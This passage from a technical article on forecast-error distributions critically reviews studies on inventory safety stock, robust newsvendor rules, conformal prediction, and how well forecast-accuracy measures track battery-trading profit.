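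The overlap may also have made GARCH look better than it is. Taken literally, the paper's formula predicts the spread of one four-week error from the error that started a week earlier. When the company places its order, three of that earlier error's four weeks are still in the future, and the paper does not explain how the calculation allows for this. In a simulation with constant variance, GARCH left less unmet demand than a formula derived from the true model. This result is a reason for caution, because a volatility model should have little to predict when variance is constant. The one-week finding doesn't have this problem.

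Their simulations of strongly skewed demand showed the same pattern as those with Student's t. Methods that assume a normal distribution gave too much protection at targets of 85% and 90%, and too little at high targets. But the methods that don't assume a distribution family also had weaknesses. With 50 observations of normal demand, the empirical quantile fell clearly short of the 99% target, and the kernel estimate tended to set stock too high.

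### A test on 153 products

For the consumer goods company whose plans are fixed for four weeks, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues developed a more elaborate method that combines shape, changing spread and correlation. The company had used the square-root rule with a normal quantile and then converted the result into a fixed number of days of forecast sales.

The four-week errors were closer to normally distributed than those in many other studies. A Shapiro-Wilk test rejected normality for 31% of the 153 products. Only 9% had a skewness above 0.5 in absolute value, and nearly all of those were negatively skewed, so their largest errors came from forecasts that were too high. Autocorrelation was a more common problem. It was strongly positive in the weekly errors of half the products, averaging 0.35.

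The method fits several families of distributions to each product's four-week forecast errors and compares the fits by AIC. After further checks, it used a beta distribution with adjustable limits for 48% of the products, a normal distribution for 45% and a logistic distribution for 7%. The logistic is symmetric with slightly heavier tails than the normal.

Heavy-tailed families are absent partly because of those checks. The company wanted to meet 98% of demand from stock, and some fitted Weibull, log-normal and Cauchy distributions required safety stocks far larger than any recorded error. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues excluded those distributions as unsupported by the data. A Cauchy distribution has a tail index of 1, which makes the expected shortage infinite however much stock the company holds, so no safety stock can meet the target.

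The study also excluded gamma distributions because they gave too little protection in the validation analysis. If that analysis was the simulation of 2025, data from the test year were used to choose the distribution families, and the results are somewhat too favourable. The study dropped another 21 products because their calculated safety stock exceeded a month of sales. These were some of the products most likely to have heavy tails, so the study is not evidence that heavy tails are rare.

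In a simulation of 2025, the new method reduced average inventory by 9.9% and peak inventory by 19.1%. Its fill rate (the share of all demand met from stock) was 97.4%, compared with 96.7% under the company's method, so both missed the target. When every product counts equally, the new method's fill rate was 0.3 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 0.1 points higher. This difference is not statistically significant, but service may still have differed. The share of weeks without a shortage was 0.8 points lower under the new method, a statistically significant difference.

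How much of the 9.9% comes from the fitted families? Fernández-Palacios and colleagues tested some of the other changes separately:

- Letting the spread depend on the forecast had no significant effect on average inventory.
- Basing the permitted shortage on the minimum production lot, even when weekly demand was larger, raised the fill rate by 0.5 points.
- Removing past errors with an unusually strong influence on the distribution reduced inventory by 7.0% without the rest of the new method.

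The last figure is hard to interpret. According to the study, both methods used the filtered errors, which would make the 9.9% an additional saving. But the study also compares the 7.0% with the 9.9% as if the filter were part of the improvement, which would leave only about 3% for everything else.

No test replaced the chosen families with a normal distribution while keeping the other changes. A calculation suggests that the effect would be modest for symmetric errors. If the production lot is twice the standard deviation of the four-week error, a fill rate of 98% allows an expected shortage of 0.04 standard deviations. Unbiased normal errors then require a safety stock of 1.36 standard deviations. Logistic errors require 1.43, which is 5% more, and errors spread evenly between two limits, an extreme case of the beta distribution, require 1.21, which is 11% less. The effect on total inventory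 would be smaller, because safety stock is only part of it and 45% of the products used the normal distribution anyway. A fair estimate would still require repeating the simulation.

### The price of flexibility

A flexible family can lead to a worse decision than a simpler one, even if it contains the true distribution, because the analyst has to estimate more parameters from the same errors. Suppose the forecast errors follow a Student's t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so the true 99% quantile is 2.57. A normal distribution with the right mean and standard deviation gives 2.33, which is 0.24 too low regardless of how many errors are available. The table shows the root-mean-square error of three estimates of this quantile. It uses large-sample formulas for independent errors, so the figures for 100 errors are rough.

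| Errors on record | Normal fit | Student's t fit | Empirical quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

With 100 forecast errors, a normal fit does as well as the correct family, because estimating the degrees of freedom adds about as much uncertainty as the normal assumption adds bias. The empirical quantile assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, but it needs almost 600 errors to outperform the normal fit. A GH distribution has more parameters, so it generally needs a longer record to justify its use.

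This could explain a result from finance that seems to favour the normal distribution. Gross, Kruger and Toerien (2025), in *Extending the Application of Dynamic Bayesian Networks in Calculating Market Risk*, made 7,286 forecasts of the expected shortfall of the S&P 500 over ten days, at the 97.5% level that banks have to use. They combined four models of volatility with either a normal or a skewed t distribution. The skewed t had a higher MAE and RMSE in every model. The increases were 13% to 32% for three models, and the RMSE rose more than sixfold for the fourth, EGARCH, an extension of GARCH.

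But the MAE and RMSE are unsuitable for this comparison. Gross and colleagues calculated them from the difference between the forecast of an extreme ten-day loss and the actual return on a single day. Most daily returns are close to zero, so the forecast of the smallest loss usually gets the best score. The standard deviation of the daily returns was 1.1%, so a bank that always forecast a loss of zero would have had an RMSE of about 0.011, lower than the best model's 0.067.

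The other tests do not favour the normal distribution either. One test of expected shortfall rejected every model under both distributions, and another rejected every model to which it could be applied. Gross and colleagues also cite a contrary 2025 study by García-Risueño, which found that heavy-tailed distributions captured the risk of large losses better than the normal distribution.

With the standard GARCH model, changing from the normal to the skewed t raised the number of days on which the loss exceeded the forecast from 10 to 21, even though the forecasts were further from the returns on average. This would happen if the forecasts were too cautious on most days and not cautious enough on others, or if the estimates of the tail were unstable. Each forecast relied on 1,264 days of data, which contain only about 126 separate ten-day periods. Estimation error is a plausible explanation,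 but it is unproven because the study doesn't separate it from other causes.

### Conditions under which the family matters

A planner can find out whether the choice matters before trying to settle which family is right. The planner fits two or three plausible families, calculates the buffer that each implies, and then calculates the expected cost of every buffer under every family. For normal errors and Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom, choosing the wrong one raises the expected cost by at most about 1% at a critical ratio of 95%, but by about 50% at 99.9%. At 95%, the planner can use the simpler distribution and work on the forecast instead.

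The family is most likely to change the decision under these conditions:

- **The buffer has to cover very rare errors.** For symmetric errors, this usually means a service level of 99% or more.
- **The errors are strongly skewed or close to a limit.** The normal buffer can then be badly wrong at ordinary service levels, especially for goods whose demand has a standard deviation as large as its mean.
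- **The user has promised a shortage rate or fill rate, or needs to know the expected loss.** Small differences in total cost are then no comfort.
- **The planner cannot correct the decision soon.** A shop that reorders every week can sell today's surplus next week, but a buyer with one order per season cannot.

The first condition creates a difficulty because the choice of distribution matters most at the service levels for which the record contains the fewest relevant errors. If 300 errors are consistent with buffers of both 3.09 and 5.07, a more sophisticated fit to those errors cannot determine which buffer is right. The planner needs a longer record, information from similar products or sites, or a physical limit on how large an error can be.

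The choice of family also matters only if the simpler properties of the errors, such as their mean and correlation, are described correctly. In Khokhlov's simulation, using the wrong mean caused the largest losses. In the earlier four-step example, accounting for the correlation between errors raises a 95% buffer by 52%, whereas switching from a normal distribution to a Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom lowers it by 8%.

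## What are the alternatives to fitting an error distribution?

A planner does not have to choose a distribution family if past errors don't show which one is right. Some methods estimate the required quantile without a formula for the whole distribution, and others find a decision that performs acceptably under every distribution with a given mean and variance. A planner can also skip the errors and compare forecasts by the decisions they lead to.

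### Forecasting quantiles directly

*Quantile regression* fits a model to a quantile, just as ordinary regression fits one to the mean. It replaces squared error with the newsvendor's lopsided penalty. To estimate the 95% quantile of the error as a function of the forecast $F$, a computer finds the line $a+bF$ with the lowest total penalty, where each error adds 0.95 per unit of distance above the line or 0.05 per unit below it. About 5% of the errors lie above the resulting line.

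The method works best when the spread or skewness of the errors depends on something the planner knows in advance. In the earlier example, a quantile regression that includes the type of day would, given enough data, approach the right buffers of 0.82 for calm days and 2.47 for volatile ones, without anyone having to choose a distribution family or model the variance.

Estimating extreme quantiles still requires long records, because the few errors above a fitted 99% line largely determine its slope. Separately fitted lines can also cross. If the 90% line is $10+0.30F$ and the 95% line is $15+0.25F$, the 90% line is higher for every forecast $F$ above 100, even though a 90% quantile cannot exceed the 95% quantile.

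Separate quantiles for each hour also don't show how the hours depend on each other. Hirsch and Ziel (2026) left quantile regression out of their comparison in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* because they needed whole price paths.

An *ensemble* is a set of such paths. Weather services produce one by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. A forecaster without such a model can add each past day's errors to tomorrow's point forecast, so 300 past days give 300 scenarios. This keeps the skewness of the errors and the correlation between hours, but no scenario can contain a larger error than the record does. Weather ensembles often have too little spread, and correcting this also requires past errors.

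### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a buffer or an interval with a guaranteed coverage rate. The errors must come from data that the forecaster did not use to fit the model. The buffer that should suffice with probability $\alpha$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ past errors, where $k$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded up. The interval extends on both sides of the forecast by the $k$-th smallest absolute error.

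The guarantee holds if the past errors and the next one are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the $n+1$ errors is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so it is at most the $k$-th smallest past error with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $\alpha$. This is true for any distribution and any forecasting model, although a bad model gives a wide interval.

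With 300 errors, the 95% buffer is the 15th-largest error and the 99% buffer is the third-largest. For 99.9%, $k$ is 301, which is more than the number of errors, so the method gives an infinite buffer. A finite one requires at least 999 errors. Conformal prediction therefore cannot be used to choose between the buffers of 3.09 and 5.07 in the earlier example, but the infinite buffer makes it obvious that there is too little data.

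The guarantee also holds only on average over all days. In the example of calm and volatile days, a constant buffer of 1.92 has 95% coverage overall but fails on 10% of the volatile days. Dividing the errors by a predicted spread before sorting them, or applying the method to the errors of a quantile regression, reduces this problem.

Independent errors from one distribution are exchangeable, but errors in a time series usually are not. If their standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5 after the record ends, a 95% buffer for normal errors fails 13.6% of the time. Autocorrelation makes the failure rate depend on recent errors. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and successive ones have a correlation of 0.58, a buffer of 1.64 still fails on 5% of days in the long run, but it fails 28% of the time on the day after an error of +2. If the process is stable, the record is long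 and the dependence between errors fades as they get further apart in time, the average coverage is approximately right, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

*Adaptive conformal inference* restores a weaker guarantee by adjusting the buffer after every outcome. Let $\varepsilon$ be the accepted failure rate and $a_t$ the rate that the method aims for on day $t$. Set $m_t=1$ if the buffer fails and 0 otherwise, and update

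$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\gamma(\varepsilon-m_t).$$

A failure lowers $a_t$, which makes the next buffer larger. Adding up the updates over $T$ days shows that the average failure rate differs from $\varepsilon$ by exactly $|a_{T+1}-a_1|/(\gamma T)$. If the buffer is infinite whenever $a_t$ is zero or less, and is set to fail whenever $a_t$ is one or more, then $a_t$ stays bounded and the difference shrinks as $T$ grows. With $\gamma=0.05$ and a starting value of 5%, it is at most two percentage points after 1,000 days. This requires no assumptions about dependence or drift. However, a run of failures can lead to an infinite buffer, which nobody can hold, and the average failure rate can be close to $\varepsilon$ even if the buffers are too large in calm months and too small in a crisis.

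### Planning for the worst distribution

*Robust optimisation* avoids estimating the shape of the distribution. In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked which order has the lowest expected cost if an opponent may choose any demand distribution with a given mean and variance. For unbiased errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer follows in a few steps. The positive part of any number is half the sum of the number and its absolute value, so

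$$\mathbb E(e-b)^+=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E|e-b|-b\big)\le\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+b^2}-b\Big).$$

The inequality holds because an average absolute value never exceeds the root mean square. The expected surplus is $b$ plus the expected shortage, so the newsvendor's expected cost is at most

$$c_o b+\frac{c_u+c_o}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+b^2}-b\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b/\sqrt{\sigma^2+b^2}=2\alpha-1$, where $\alpha$ is the critical ratio. Solving for $b$ gives Scarf's buffer:

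$$b=\sigma\,\frac{2\alpha-1}{2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}} .$$

The expected cost is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{c_uc_o}$, whatever the distribution. The table compares this buffer with the one calculated from a normal distribution, for a standard deviation of 1.

| Critical ratio | Normal buffer | Scarf's buffer | Extra cost of Scarf's buffer if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
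| 80% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.4% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 7% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.92 | 85% |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 15.79 | 369% |

The two buffers are close at moderate critical ratios. For the wetsuit, with a ratio of 80%, Scarf's rule gives an order of 4,078 and the normal assumption gives 4,196. If demand is normal, using Scarf's order lowers the expected profit of \$222,000 by about \$140.

At 99%, Scarf's buffer protects against a distribution in which the error is +9.95 standard deviations one time in a hundred and −0.10 the rest of the time. If a surplus unit costs 1 and a missing unit costs 99, the worst-case expected cost is 9.95 with Scarf's buffer and 12.6 with the normal one, which is 27% higher. But if the errors are normal, Scarf's buffer costs 85% more than the normal one. If the errors have ordinary heavy tails, such as those of Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom, Scarf's buffer costs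 39% more than the best buffer at 99%, while the normal buffer costs only 2% more.

The rule can also be too cautious in the other direction. If demand cannot be negative, it sets the order to zero when the critical ratio is below $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ is mean demand and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. In Gallego and colleagues' example, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 200, which puts this limit at 80%. The critical ratio is only 59%, so the rule sets the order to zero. Ordering nothing would lose \$1,000 in goodwill on average, while the order based on log-normal demand earned \$1,806 when demand was log-normal.

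### The heavy tail behind Scarf's rule

Critics object that no real demand takes only two values. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, reply that the order is what matters, and that it is also the best order for a continuous distribution. The slope of the worst-case shortage above explains this. Each extra unit of buffer reduces the expected shortage by the probability that the error exceeds the buffer. Scarf's rule therefore acts as if

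$$P(e>b)=\frac12\left(1-\frac{b}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+b^2}}\right),$$

which is a Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and scale $\sigma/\sqrt2$. This distribution has infinite variance, although every distribution that the rule guards against has variance $\sigma^2$. When demand cannot be negative, the distribution is cut off at the lower end and the remaining probability is placed at zero.

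Das and colleagues extend this link, which earlier authors knew of, to a planner who knows the mean and the average $r$-th power of demand, for any $r$ above 1. At high critical ratios, the robust order is optimal for a distribution with a power-law tail of index $r$, so knowing a higher power makes the rule less cautious. They calculate orders at a critical ratio of 99.998% for log-normal demand whose mean and standard deviation are both 50. The optimal order is 1,080 units, the robust order based on the fifth power is 1,390, and Scarf's formula gives about 5,640. But the average fifth power is even harder to estimate than the kurtosis, so a planner who knows it reliably probably has enough data to fit the tail.

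They also mix standard demand distributions with the heavy-tailed one implied by the robust rule. At high critical ratios, a small share of the heavy-tailed distribution is enough to make the robust order cheaper than the order based on the standard distribution. The test favours the robust order because that order is, by construction, the best one for the heavy-tailed distribution.

### When the mean and variance are wrong

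Scarf's rule assumes that the mean and variance are known. In *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues examined a supermarket's daily sales of a drinking-water product. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the mean and standard deviation from each month's sales. The next month's mean fell inside its interval in only 2 of 11 cases, and the next month's standard deviation in only 1 of 11.

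Their remedy is to let the imaginary opponent choose a distribution with a different mean and variance, at a price of $\theta$ times its squared distance from the nearest distribution with the estimated ones. The distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When leftovers are worthless, the selling price is $p$ and $\theta$ is large enough, the best order is

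$$q=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{2\alpha-1}{2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}-\frac{p}{4\theta}.$$

This is Scarf's order minus a correction for mistrust of the estimates. For smaller $\theta$ the formula changes and the order shrinks towards zero.

A higher selling price can therefore reduce the order. With a unit cost of 3, mean demand of 4, a standard deviation of 2.5 and $\theta=4$, raising the price from 24.5 to 40 reduces the order from 5.3 to 4.2, while Scarf's order rises from 6.9 to 8.0. Liu and colleagues treat this as an insight into how mistrust affects ordering. The effect depends on keeping $\theta$ fixed, because at a higher price lower demand hurts the seller more, while the opponent's penalty for lowering demand stays the same. If $\theta$ rises in proportion to the price, the effect disappears.

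They tested the new rule by choosing an order from one month's sales and evaluating it on the next month's. From August to September, when demand changed most, ordering by the empirical distribution earned \$3.24 on average. Scarf's rule earned 36% more and the new rule up to 82% more. From January to February, the gains were 8% for Scarf's rule and up to 17% for the new rule.

The larger figures come from using the value of $\theta$ that worked best in the test month, which nobody could have known beforehand. When Liu and colleagues chose $\theta$ by cross-validation on the earlier month, the profit was close to that of Scarf's rule in both cases. The new rule never orders more than Scarf's, so it can improve on Scarf's rule only when Scarf's order turns out too high. The results support caution after unstable months, but a seller still needs a way to choose $\theta$ in advance.

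### Murphy diagrams

Robust rules change the decision but not the forecast. A user with several forecasts can instead check which one leads to better decisions. *Murphy diagrams* show this for choices that depend on whether an outcome exceeds a threshold, such as whether to start a spare power plant.

Suppose that preparing for demand above a threshold $t$ costs \$1 and avoids a loss of \$20 if demand does exceed it. Preparing pays if the probability is above 5%, which means that the 95% quantile of demand is above $t$. More generally, a user who follows a forecast $x$ of the quantile at $\alpha$ prepares when $x>t$. If $y$ is the actual demand, the cost of a wrong choice is proportional to

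$$S_t(x,y)=\begin{cases}1-\alpha & \text{if } y\le t<x \text{ (needless preparation)}\\ \alpha & \text{if } x\le t<y \text{ (missing preparation)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) prove in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that every consistent scoring function for a quantile is a weighted sum of these simple penalties over all thresholds, apart from technical exceptions. Quantile loss gives every threshold the same weight. For example, if two median forecasts are 7 and 12 and the outcome is 10, the forecast of 7 misleads users with thresholds between 7 and 10. The forecast of 12 misleads those with thresholds between 10 and 12. The absolute errors, 3 and 2, are the lengths of these ranges.

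A Murphy diagram plots the average penalty of each forecast against the threshold $t$. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast scores at least as well under every consistent scoring function. If the curves cross, the better forecast depends on the user's threshold. Ehm and colleagues also plot the difference between the curves with a 95% confidence band, because a small gap may be due to chance.

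The same construction works for the mean. The penalty is then $|y-t|$ whenever $t$ lies between the forecast and the outcome, which is the regret of someone deciding whether to invest $t$ to receive $y$. But each diagram covers yes-or-no decisions about a single quantity, while a battery operator has to compare the prices of many hours.

### Training a forecast on its decisions

*Decision-focused learning* uses the cost of the decision to train the forecasting model. Let $f_w(x_i)$ be the forecast that a model with parameters $w$ makes from the data $x_i$, let $d$ be the rule that turns a forecast into a decision, and let $C$ be the cost of that decision when $y_i$ occurs. Training searches for the parameters that minimise

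$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n C\big(d(f_w(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

Quantile regression is the simplest case. The newsvendor's decision is the forecast quantile itself and the cost is proportional to quantile loss, so training is straightforward. Training is harder for batteries because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the chosen hours, and therefore the profit, the same. The algorithm then has no indication of which way to adjust the parameters, so researchers replace the profit with a smoother approximation.

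The approach makes most sense for one stable decision with known costs, where a limited model can focus on predicting the outcomes that matter accurately. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* cites a study in which it raised energy storage profits on new data but required much more computing. Lipiecki and colleagues cite other studies in which some of these methods earned less than ordinary forecasts.

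They also raise practical objections. Many companies buy their forecasts and can't retrain the model. Others use one forecast in generation, trading and risk management, each with its own costs. The forecasts can also be hard to interpret. A model trained on squared error estimates the mean, but a model trained on battery profit may produce numbers that aren't plausible prices. For example, it could rank the hours from 1 to 24 by price, which would be enough to schedule some batteries perfectly but couldn't be used to estimate tomorrow's electricity bill.

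### Which measures track battery profit?

Companies that cannot train their own model can still choose among existing forecasts. To find a good criterion for choosing, Lipiecki and colleagues compared the 192 German price forecasts mentioned earlier, which combine three types of model with eight specifications and eight choices of training period. For each forecast, they simulated trading from 2020 to 2024 with each of two 3 MWh batteries, one that charges fully in an hour and one that takes three hours.

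The study's abstract mentions seven measures of forecast quality, but the results cover six. The table gives each measure's average rank correlation with profit in rolling 365-day windows.

| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Joint spread of the day's 24 errors | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Rank correlation between forecast and actual prices within the day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
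| Distance in hours from the true cheapest and most expensive hours | −0.76 | −0.84 |
| Price difference from the true cheapest and most expensive hours | −0.96 | −0.90 |

The joint spread is the logarithm of the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix, calculated without subtracting the bias. It falls when errors get smaller or more strongly correlated, and correlated errors distort the shape of the price curve less.

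The correlation of −0.96 is to be expected, because for a one-hour battery without losses, the last measure is essentially the profit lost by choosing the wrong hours. The rank correlation's link to the one-hour battery's profit is more informative, because the rank correlation is calculated without using the battery's choices. But by the end of 2024, that link had weakened from about 0.8 to 0.26. Solar power had by then created a second period of low prices around midday, which also weakened the measure based on distance in hours.

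The batteries also had to complete a full cycle every day, even at a loss. In 2020 the three-hour battery would have earned only €1.70 per MWh with perfect foresight, and the worst forecast lost €1.73. An operator who can leave the battery idle also needs to know whether the price difference will cover the costs. That knowledge has no value when the battery must trade anyway, so the study may understate the value of forecasting price levels accurately.

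### Does only the order of prices matter?

*When Forecast Accuracy Fails* argues that intraday trading depends mainly on the order of prices. It measures how well a forecast matches that order with *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs of time slots ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. In 24,000 simulations, trading on artificial forecasts with τ above about 0.85 to 0.95 earned 97% to 100% of the revenue available with perfect foresight.

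The argument is correct for a battery that has no losses or wear and ends the day with as much energy as it started with. Any change to its schedule moves energy from some hours to others, and moving a unit is profitable exactly when it later sells for more than it cost. All that matters is which of the two prices is higher, even if the battery has limited power and capacity.

The study's own battery has a round-trip efficiency of 90.25% and a wear cost of €4 per MWh. It must buy 1.108 MWh for every MWh it sells. If power costs €10 in one hour and €20 in a later one, the profit per MWh sold is

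$$20-1.108\times10-4=4.92 .$$

If both prices are €100 higher, the same trade loses €5.88. A forecast that is €100 too high all day has a perfect τ, but it would keep this battery idle when it should trade. The study's statement that forecasts with the same order lead to identical decisions is therefore wrong for the battery it simulates. The order can still explain most of the revenue when price differences are large compared with losses and wear.

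The threshold is also less reliable than the study suggests, because it depends on the kind of forecast as well as the decision. The artificial forecasts were mixtures of actual prices and random noise, and they varied less than real prices. Two other ways of generating them raised the threshold to between 0.95 and 0.99.

| Forecast | MAE (€/MWh) | τ | Share of perfect-foresight revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
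| Machine learning and day-ahead prices combined | 1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |
| Day-ahead prices | 2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
| Machine learning | 2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Yesterday's prices (persistence) | 30.1 | 0.000 | 32.8% |

These results for actual forecasts from 2023 to 2025 cannot show that τ is better than the MAE, because both rank the forecasts in the same order as revenue. No forecast has a τ between 0 and 0.918, where the two measures might disagree. In the study, cutting the MAE from 2.75 to 1.30 was worth less than €9 a day.

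### Do better probabilistic forecasts earn more?

Hirsch and Ziel compared seven models that forecast the whole distribution of German day-ahead prices from the end of 2018 to 2023, using a 10 MWh battery with different charging speeds and up to two cycles a day. The best models used Student's t distributions whose centre and spread changed with market conditions. Their average CRPS, a score for whole distributions, was 10.8, compared with 13.5 for a common regression model combined with resampled past errors.

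When Hirsch and Ziel scheduled the battery to maximise expected profit, the models with the best scores also produced the highest profits. This is weak evidence for probabilistic forecasts, because expected profit depends only on the mean price in each hour. The rest of the distribution matters when the operator wants to avoid days with low profit. Hirsch and Ziel therefore also scheduled the battery to maximise average profit over the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of days.

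For the worst 10% and 25%, the regression model with resampled errors earned the highest total profit despite its poorer score, because it underestimated risk. Profits fell below its predicted 10% quantile on about one day in three instead of one in ten. The best-scoring models also underestimated risk, but their rate was below 20%. The regression model's higher profits came with more bad days, so it was not a better forecast for an operator who wanted protection.

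Some trading tests even reward dishonest forecasts. In one popular strategy, the trader bids to buy in the hour with the lowest median price and offers to sell in the hour with the highest. An upper quantile of the forecast sets the most the trader will pay, and a lower quantile sets the least the trader will accept. Suppose the two prices are independent and normal with means of €50 and €100 and standard deviations of €10, the limits are the 80% and 20% quantiles, the battery has no losses, and neither order goes through unless both succeed. An honest forecast then leads to a trade on 64% of days and an average daily profit of €36.5 per MWh. If the forecaster reports double the true standard deviation, trades happen on 91% of days and the average profit rises to €47.3. Almost every trade is profitable in this market, so the honest limits mainly prevent profitable trades.

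Judging a forecast by profit can also hide large errors that matter to someone else. Suppose prices over four hours are 20, 30, 80 and 90, and a forecast swaps the middle two. An operator with a one-hour battery limited to one cycle would buy in the first hour and sell in the last, earning the maximum of 70 per MWh. With a battery that needs two hours to charge and two to discharge, the operator would buy in the first and third hours and sell in the second and fourth, expecting to earn 120 but receiving only 20. An operator who chose this forecast for its profit with the first battery would have to repeat the comparison before using it for the second.
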